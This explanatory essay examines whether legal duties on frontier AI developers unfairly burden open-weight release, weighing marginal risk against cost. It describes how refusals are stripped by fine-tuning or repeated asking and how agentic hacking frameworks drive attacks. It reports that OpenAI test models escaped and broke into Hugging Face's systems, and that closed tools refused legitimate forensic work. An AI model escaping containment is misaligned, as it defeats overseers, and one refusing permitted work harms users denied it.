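# Regulating open-weight frontier AI models: whether it taxes openness, and how to draft duties that do not

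## What open-weight release is and which duties are in dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are examples. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer, and others use it through a service the developer runs. Both kinds now include models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable of their time. Governments have begun to place legal duties on the companies that build these models.

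Many of these duties are worded the same way for open and closed developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, advises core safety measures before release for both. But the same wording can affect them very differently. A company that has published its weights cannot switch the model off everywhere, so requiring an off switch comes close to banning publication. Critics call such rules a tax on openness. Defenders reply that publication brings its own risks, which the law may fairly take into account. In July 2026, the dispute prompted a letter from industry and a response from Anthropic.

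### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with incoming text to compute what text should follow. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

Training sets their values. The developer starts from random numbers, has the program guess the next fragment of a text, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it better. After trillions of such fragments, the weights hold more or less everything the model can do. Getting there is expensive: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.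 Someone who downloads the file gets the result of that spending and pays only for the computers to run it on. (For a model the size of Kimi K3 these are data-centre machines, so "anyone can run it" means anyone who can rent them.)

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights that already work and uses a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Other people use it to adapt a published model to a task such as drafting contracts, or to a minority language that the original developer neglected. A person or company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is a downstream modifier.

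Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), so that the student gains part of the teacher's ability. Because this requires only the answers, people can also distil closed models, within the limits the service sets. Those limits do not apply to anyone who has the weights. A student can also become capable with far less training computation than its teacher needed, so a law that identifies frontier models by their training computation could miss it.

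### From closed service to full release

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of release, from a model that no outsider can use to one published in full. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney offers its image model only through its own application. Anthropic lets programmers send requests to Claude from their own software through an API, and OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. All four of these models count as closed.

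At the next step, people can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The research collaboration BigScience also released the training data and code for its model BLOOM, under a licence that restricts some uses. A fully open release has no such restrictions. The step from paid fine-tuning to download matters most for the legal dispute, because a developer can revoke any form of access short of download.

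People often call every downloadable model "open source", but most are not. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on using or changing it. Meta publishes the code for running Llama but not the code for training it, and attaches restrictive terms. The licence for Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. An exemption for "open source" AI, read strictly, might therefore not cover one of the strongest open-weight models.

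Licence terms are also a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. They therefore hold that governance must address access to the weights, whatever the licence says.

### What publication changes

Three facts about publication carry most of the legal argument.

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier for casual users. A determined user will find a copy that somebody saved or hosted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix than in a closed model, which its developer can correct for every user at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

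Users can change the model, including whatever makes it refuse. They can fine-tune it on harmful examples or undo its safety training. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the model. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the model occasionally refused but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

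Some protection does remain in the weights after release, however. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the company's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, the published version solves 81% of the problems in one cyber test, modestly fewer than the 90.5% solved by an unrestricted version.

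Third, the developer does not see how people use their copies. Closed developers rely heavily on system-level safeguards, which operate around the model and include input and output filters, account checks and monitoring for misuse. As AISI explains, these safeguards require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Most developers of large open models retain some control because they also sell access to them. Moonshot, for example, sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It can still monitor and ban that service's customers, and a rival host can monitor its own, but nobody can monitor all the copies.

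Closed models are vulnerable too. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate, and they warn that closed weights could be stolen, although they knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Open and closed models therefore differ by degree on modification, but the difference on recall is almost absolute, so drafters need to treat the two issues separately.

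### What publication gives

Users gain the control that the developer loses. They can run the model on their own machines without sending data back to the developer, and they can build on it knowing that nobody will alter or retire it. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes an Nvidia model that transcribes recorded calls on a single graphics chip, which lets a bank keep recordings of its customers in-house.

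Open-weight release also benefits outside research. Some safety work requires access to the weights, including part of what AISI's Model Transparency team does. More testers are also more likely to find a flaw, though they may still miss it.

The price gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. Artificial Analysis found a much smaller gap between Kimi K3, which averaged $0.94 per task, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $1.04. The Kimi K3 figure reflects the price its developer, Moonshot, charged before releasing the weights. Once a model's weights are out, any firm with the hardware can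 offer it for less than the developer charges, unless the licence prevents this, as the Kimi K3.1 Pro licence may for larger hosts.

Nobody really knows the economic value of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it, so they used estimates for open-source software, including one that it contributes about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run. Open-source software, which anyone can read, rebuild and correct, is an imperfect proxy for model weights.

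### How close open models are to closed ones

How open-weight models compare with closed ones depends on the test and the date. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of general ability. Kimi K3 scored 57 points, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model that people could download that day, GLM-5.2, scored 51.

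In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or withheld answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best closed and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Open developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the new tasks may reward something that closed models do better, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which. About a week later, PYMNTS wrote that the gap had narrowed again, citing a financial research benchmark on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

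Measuring the lag in time makes the figures a little easier to compare. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the May gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The most recent count, in machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Such a count rises by one each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of Raschka's work.

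The lag is somewhat longer for hacking ability, which governments watch most closely. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

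AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together that month and found it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, against 76.2% for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their system-level safeguards off. By October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

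All of these 2026 estimates fall between two and seven months. A fixed legal threshold that covers only the best closed models today will probably cover open models within a year, so drafters cannot assume that only smaller models will be released openly.

### The duties

Most of what frontier developers do about severe risk is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law. Those laws, and the bills that would follow them, contain eight main kinds of duty.

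| Duty | What the developer must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Write down, and follow, a plan for finding and limiting severe risks | Before release and throughout |
| Testing | Measure dangerous capabilities, sometimes with outside evaluators | Mainly before release |
| Approval | Wait for a regulator's permission to release | Before release |
| Transparency report | Publish what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks remain | At release |
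| Incident report | Tell an authority about serious incidents, usually by a deadline | Mainly after release |
| Security of weights | Guard the weights against theft and leaks | For as long as the weights are secret |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to stop the model | During training and after release |
| Liability | Pay for harm that the model causes or that the developer failed to prevent | After harm |

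A transparency report takes much the same work whether or not the developer releases the weights. Release does affect a shutdown duty, which assumes that someone can still reach every copy of the model. Incident reporting assumes that the developer hears of incidents, and the EU's Code already makes a small allowance for open models here. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges how hard these models are to monitor after release, and directs their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Liability is also difficult to assign, because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it is unclear who should answer for a model that somebody else has altered. Whether a testing duty treats open and closed models alike depends on whether the developer has to test the model it publishes or the ones that users could make from it. The duty to secure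 the weights favours openness, if anything, since it lapses once the developer has deliberately published them.

So we can conclude very little from a duty's label. For each duty, we need to ask whether it penalises publication by burdening an open developer more than the added risk of publishing can justify and, if so, whether a drafter can reword it to remove the penalty without losing the protection.

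## When a duty amounts to a tax on openness

Take one developer with one finished model, who can either publish the weights or keep them and sell access. A legal duty will cost this developer something in either case, and will prevent some harm in either case. Call the cost C and the harm prevented H. The duty is a tax on openness when

C(open) − C(closed) > H(open) − H(closed)

A duty amounts to a tax on openness when releasing a model openly adds more to the cost of complying than it adds to the harm that compliance prevents. The size of the tax is the difference between those two increases.

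H is an expected value, the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, and it covers only marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia. The model duplicates an existing risk, so a duty to suppress that information would prevent no harm.

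The extra cost, C, can never exceed the value the developer puts on publishing. A developer who finds a duty too expensive or impossible to meet can keep the weights private, and then loses only what publication would have brought.

A duty can be unfair to open developers even if it costs every developer the same. Suppose a law requires every developer to filter the requests that reach its own service. The filter costs the same whether or not the weights are public, but it prevents less harm if they are, because a determined criminal can run a copy without it. By the inequality, this duty is therefore a tax on openness.

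A duty can be worth keeping and still tax openness. Suppose a duty prevents $20 million of harm at a cost of $1 million under closed release, and $22 million of harm at a cost of $6 million under open release. Its benefits exceed its costs in both cases, so it should not be repealed. But the open developer pays $5 million more to prevent $2 million more harm, so a drafter should look for wording that lowers the open developer's cost.

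### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A law requires developers to test each model for help with cyberattacks, in every form that users could obtain, and to fix what they find before release. For a closed model, this means testing the service, which costs $2 million. For an open model, it also means removing the refusals, fine-tuning the model on hacking material and testing it again, which brings the total to $5 million. Openness therefore adds $3 million, however capable the model is.

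Sometimes the tests will catch a serious danger in a model that the developer would otherwise have released. Catching it saves $110 million under open release, where nobody could have cut off the misuse, compared with $30 million under closed release, where the developer would have noticed the misuse after some weeks and cut it off.

| | Model far behind the frontier | Model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
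| Chance that the tests catch a serious danger | 1% | 10% |
| Harm prevented under closed release | $0.3m | $3m |
| Harm prevented under open release | $1.1m | $11m |
| Extra harm prevented under open release | $0.8m | $8m |
| Extra cost under open release | $3m | $3m |
| Result | Tax of $2.2m | No tax |

The result reverses when the chance of catching something is 3.75%, because 3.75% of $80 million is $3 million. For the weaker model, the duty also costs more than it saves under closed release, where $2 million is spent to prevent $0.3 million of harm. Exempting weak models would remove the tax and lose very little protection.

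Nobody has real figures this good, least of all for the first row, but the arithmetic still helps locate a disagreement. Someone who calls this duty a tax near the frontier must believe that the tests will rarely find anything, that being able to withdraw a model is worth much less than $80 million, or that testing modified versions costs far more than $3 million. People can look for evidence on each of these claims.

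### Five ways the extra cost arises

The simplest case is a duty that applies only to open release. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), describes repeated proposals in the US Congress to license frontier models for open release only if they are low-risk. When a duty applies only to open release, both terms for closed models in the inequality are zero, so the test is whether the duty's burden exceeds the harm it prevents. Singling out open release is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't by itself show that the duty is a tax on openness.

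Other duties apply to all developers but are harder to meet once a model's weights are published, as with the extra testing in the worked example. Meeting them can also mean losing performance. A closed developer can leave hacking skills in a model and offer them only to customers it has checked, whereas an open developer who wants to withhold them from criminals has to remove them for everybody. Moonshot accepted such a loss when it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

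Open developers cannot meet some duties at all. Kapoor and colleagues argued that making developers responsible for downstream use is "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers. Their examples were liability and watermarking (a hidden mark that identifies text or images as AI-made), if a law applied either one strictly to the original developer regardless of what others did to the model. Developers who cannot comply lose the whole value of publishing, which is the most a duty can take from them. Such a duty works as a ban on open release, so its supporters need to show that publication does enough extra harm to justify a ban. The argument applies only to duties over downstream use, because a developer can still test a model, document it and remove dangerous data before publishing.

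A duty of uncertain scope also burdens open developers more than closed ones. Brooks complains that state bills exempt cheap or small models and then drop everyone else over a "regulatory cliff", into liability that no developer can estimate, under standards of care based mostly on closed companies' practices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it publishes a model that later enables a large attack. Closed developers face unclear law too, but they can release a model now and tighten access once a court clarifies the law. Open developers can't, so they have to guess correctly before release.

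Finally, the developer may have no revenue from the model to pay for compliance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that start-ups and open-source developers cannot pass such costs on to consumers. A $3 million compliance cost is therefore more likely to stop the release, even though the amount is the same for any developer. Also selling access to the model, as Moonshot does, may recover little of that cost, because competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

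### The same words and unequal burdens

A law is formally neutral if the same words apply to open and closed models. It is neutral in effect if the burdens differ only as much as the risks do. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warned that proposals that don't distinguish between open and closed developers can still "yield asymmetric compliance burdens". Their example was liability for whatever people generate with a model or its derivatives, which would make an open developer liable for thousands of variants it has never seen, while a closed developer would be liable for one model that it controls.

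California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 is a clear example from outside AI. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that this suits Apple or Microsoft, which have accounts and the staff to build the signal. But many versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, are made by volunteers and have no central accounts. The Act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code that ended up in somebody else's system. The drafters had assumed that one company controls the whole product, and did not set out to penalise open source.

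After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the text to cover only finished consumer products and exempt anyone who distributes software on terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The text no longer treats all distributors alike, but its effects are closer to neutral. The change probably reduces protection only slightly, because companies with the necessary accounts can still check ages elsewhere.

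That last condition may fail for a frontier model. If a model can help with serious attacks and runs on a private machine, there may be no company further along that can check anything. Slater's general rule that duties should follow what each party knows and controls still holds, but here it puts the duty on the developer in the weeks before release, when the developer knows the model best and controls every copy.

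### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

The launch of Kimi K3, and talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models, made this a public dispute. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

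The signatories do not explain what evidence would make a restriction timely. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for products that a company can withdraw, but it is harder to defend for open weights, because a model shown to cause harm stays in circulation. The signatories also argue mainly against prohibition and say almost nothing about testing, reporting or liability, so a company could sign and still support mandatory tests.

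Most of the signatories would profit from plentiful open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for a fee, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) describes the general strategy of making one layer of a technology cheap to increase demand for the layer you sell. OpenAI and Google, whose main models are closed, signed over the following weekend. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have signed because the letter commits signatories to little.

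Kapoor and colleagues also have some stake in the debate. Many of them work at universities, but others were staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI. Their point about downstream control does not depend on their affiliations, since anyone can check that a developer has no access to a copy of its model on somebody else's computer.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. The tests should then show whether openness adds risk. Amodei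 also disputed the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years.

This approach is formally neutral and has a capability threshold, which works like the exemption for weak models in the worked example. Whether it would be neutral in effect depends on what the tests require of an open developer and what happens to a model that fails them.

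Anthropic's commercial interest is as plain as Nvidia's, since open models undercut the access it sells. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which gives Anthropic a direct grievance. The same article says that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the capability in question. Open developers can use this marginal-risk argument too, which is awkward for Anthropic, but its positions are consistent because it was asking to keep selling a service that it could still switch off.

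### Whether equal rules entrench incumbents

Critics of precaution do not accept that equal rules are enough. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, calls the safety campaign regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hold back their competitors. Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a company known for an open image model (AI Frontiers, *Ben Brooks*), argues that closed developers can more easily satisfy export controls, licences and vague liability rules because they keep custody of their models. Mishcon de Reya calls equal testing defensible in principle but notes that a rich laboratory can carry it out more easily than a small open-source team.

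These objections conflate two burdens, a lack of custody over released copies and a lack of money. The first comes from openness and appears in the inequality as a higher C(open). The second depends on the developer's size, since a small closed start-up would struggle to pay for a $2 million test as much as a small open one, while Meta or Google could pay for it under either kind of release. Comparing the same developer under open and closed release separates the two burdens. Exemptions for small developers or publicly funded testing would help those short of money, but they wouldn't help a large company meet a duty over copies it cannot reach.

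The two sides' practical disagreement is narrower than their language. Brooks would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document their decision. Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's capability threshold "the right structure" and doubts only that AI companies should set it alone. Both sides could probably accept a testing duty for the most capable models. They differ more over what the government may do with the results.

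### A price or a penalty

People who favour heavier duties on open release may reject the word "tax". They could argue that if publication does more harm, making the publisher bear the cost is a price rather than a penalty, like charging a factory for its smoke.

The inequality already accounts for much of this objection, because a burden that only matches the extra harm doesn't count as a tax. Liability requires a small change to the definition, since damages shift the loss from the victim to the developer after the harm has happened. If H counted only prevented harm, nearly every liability rule would look like a tax on whoever paid most, so for liability H should also include compensation for harm that the release caused.

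But some duties amount to a ban. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off every copy, however much it spends, so a duty to do so rules out open release. A legislature that thinks open release of some model would do more harm than good should say so and prohibit it. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, makes a similar case for candour in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Some safety policies are incompatible with open models as a side effect, and he thinks advocates may still support them but should admit the damage.

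The price also has to fall on the party that can prevent misuse most cheaply. Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often these "least-cost avoiders". If a hosting company could stop an abuse for $1 million and the developer could stop it only for $10 million, charging the developer is wasteful even if the abuse would do $12 million of damage. Copies on private machines have no hosting company, so the cheapest precaution may well be one the developer takes before release.

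Fair regulation would also impose duties on closed developers for the risks they create. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Mishcon de Reya recounts. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and their weights were not public. A law that addresses the dangers of publishing weights but ignores the dangers of running powerful models in-house sets C(closed), the burden on closed developers, too low.

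### Credit for public benefits

If the law may charge open developers for harm to third parties, it seems only consistent to credit them for benefits to third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face also produced such a benefit. The Next Web reports that American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the forensic work was done with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions. Its developer, Z.ai, gets little of the value of that work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a less obvious benefit, in which one developer's openness makes even a rival's model cheaper to adapt.

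Even Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to openness, called its economic benefits largely undocumented. Advocates who measure a release's risks against what already exists should measure its benefits the same way, rather than counting the whole value of open AI. If people can already download a model that is nearly as good, one more release adds little risk and little benefit.

With that baseline, the objection changes the test only where a duty discourages publication, because a developer who pays the extra cost and publishes anyway still delivers the full benefits. In the earlier hypothetical case of a model near the frontier, the duty costs $3 million more under open release and prevents $8 million more harm. If the expense leads one developer in ten to keep the weights private, and each lost release would have brought the public $60 million after subtracting the harm it would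 still have done, the expected loss is $6 million. Subtracting that loss from the $8 million of prevented harm leaves a benefit of $2 million. The extra cost is $3 million, so the duty becomes a tax of $1 million.

A lighter safety duty is a clumsy way to reward such benefits, however, because it gives the most relief where the duty was most expensive, which may be where the model is most dangerous. Governments can reward openness directly. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote the adoption of American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

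## How much risk open release adds

Whether a duty taxes openness depends on how much extra harm it prevents when a developer publishes a model's weights, which depends on how much danger publication adds. For most threats, nobody could say in 2024 how much that was. There is more evidence now, mostly about cyberattacks, with some about biological weapons.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling, in which security engineers list who might attack a system and how. The analyst takes one narrow threat at a time, because "cyber risk" as a whole is too broad to compare with anything. For cyberattacks, they used the example of automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other programs for exploitable flaws.

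| Step | Question | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws in software |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A lot: attackers have long had free tools that automate the search |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage? | Layers of security, defenders who run the same tools first, rewards for reporting flaws |
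| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of success with one, and closed providers might miss the misuse too |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes: models help them as well, and they know their own systems better |
| 6. Assumptions | What must hold for this to be right? | Defenders keep better tools, invest in using them, and the balance does not shift sharply |

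They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because open image models had already produced vast numbers of them and no good defence was in sight. They also checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and found that all but one were incomplete. This left the question open, since the lack of a complete study is not evidence that a model is safe.

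The method's creators say it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of and does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits. Its last step is probably the most useful, because later readers can see from it which facts would overturn the answer.

### What attackers have done since

The answer at step 4 is out of date. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself and try one approach after another (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers originally built these frameworks to probe systems with the owner's permission. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with either cheap, capable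 open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such tools on 8,105 machines. The count is a rough guide to scale and doesn't separate criminals from legitimate testers, or open models from closed ones.

In cyber, open models seem to have added volume and persistence more than new abilities, though nobody has published an estimate of how much they have added. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness being exploited, and it judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Resold access is also a substitute for open models, so without them many of these attacks would presumably continue at a higher price. An open model's lasting advantage to a criminal is that no provider can cut off access.

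Open models save state attackers more work. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models for their intelligence needs instead of developing their own from scratch. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Frontier models' cyber abilities are also growing fast. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026) cites an AISI estimate that they were doubling about every four months in April 2026, whereas they had previously doubled every eight months. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers had planted no flaw in it. If open models keep trailing the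 frontier in cyber by six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in October, then by the summer of 2027 at the latest people will be able to download a model that can solve the test.

### How dangerous a modified model becomes

People can remove the safeguards from published weights, so testing a model only as released misses its most dangerous version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI addressed this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The researchers acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused a request, with little loss of general ability, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

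For the biology tests, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it on relevant science. The modified model beat the human expert baseline on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI's closed model o3 outperformed it on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

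Training the model on 264 practice challenges barely improved its hacking, and its gain on professional-level ones stayed within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated networks it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily and abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers try to correct these habits in every new general-purpose model, so a future open model could become a much better hacker without being trained to hack.

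OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) bases the release decision on whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cyber, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the weights.

The study may overstate the marginal risk and understate the absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open models as they modified gpt-oss, which makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. But their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it brought in outside testers.

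Its reassurance is out of date in any case. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were as good at hacking as closed models newer than o3. In biology, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. Open models may well have reached that level by now, though the published estimates of how far they trail closed models come from general and cyber tests, which are a weak guide to laboratory skills.

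### Safeguards that travel with the weights

If a developer could build protection into the weights, publication would add less risk and a heavier duty would be harder to justify. The most developed method is filtering the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that it has a tenfold advantage over defences added later, which is the best result so far, but OpenAI's results were disappointing. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

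Thinning data is much milder than removing it, so both results can be right. However, a filtered model that can search the web may be able to look up part of what its developer left out. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the modified model's improvement in biology to the loss of its refusals and to the web browser. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find online, and worst for a general skill such as hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

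Other researchers try to make a model resist harmful retraining, so that an attacker who trains it on dangerous material gains little. Developers have begun to use such techniques in real releases, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining, and that nobody can yet reliably measure how well a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, acknowledge the criticism that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail under attack, but they think it is far too early to give up on them and want open developers to spend more on the problem.

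Modular training, a newer idea, aims to keep an ability in a separable part of the model, so that a developer could publish the rest and reserve the complete version for customers it has checked. Amodei mentions recent research on it by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer, but gives no results. The method works for open release if training the missing ability back in would cost an attacker nearly as much as teaching it to an ordinary model.

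None of these methods yet justifies assuming that a capable open model's safeguards are permanent. They may still make misuse hard enough to stop casual offenders.

### What to compare a release with

Every estimate so far depends on a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator allows any release that adds less than $5 million a year in expected harm, compared with what people can already do. If twelve successive releases each add $4 million, all twelve pass, and expected harm rises by $48 million a year.

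If the regulator instead compared each release with a world that has no open models, the twelfth model would appear responsible for $48 million, although withholding it would avert only $4 million. A thirteenth model that equalled the twelfth would appear responsible for the same amount, although withholding it would avert nothing.

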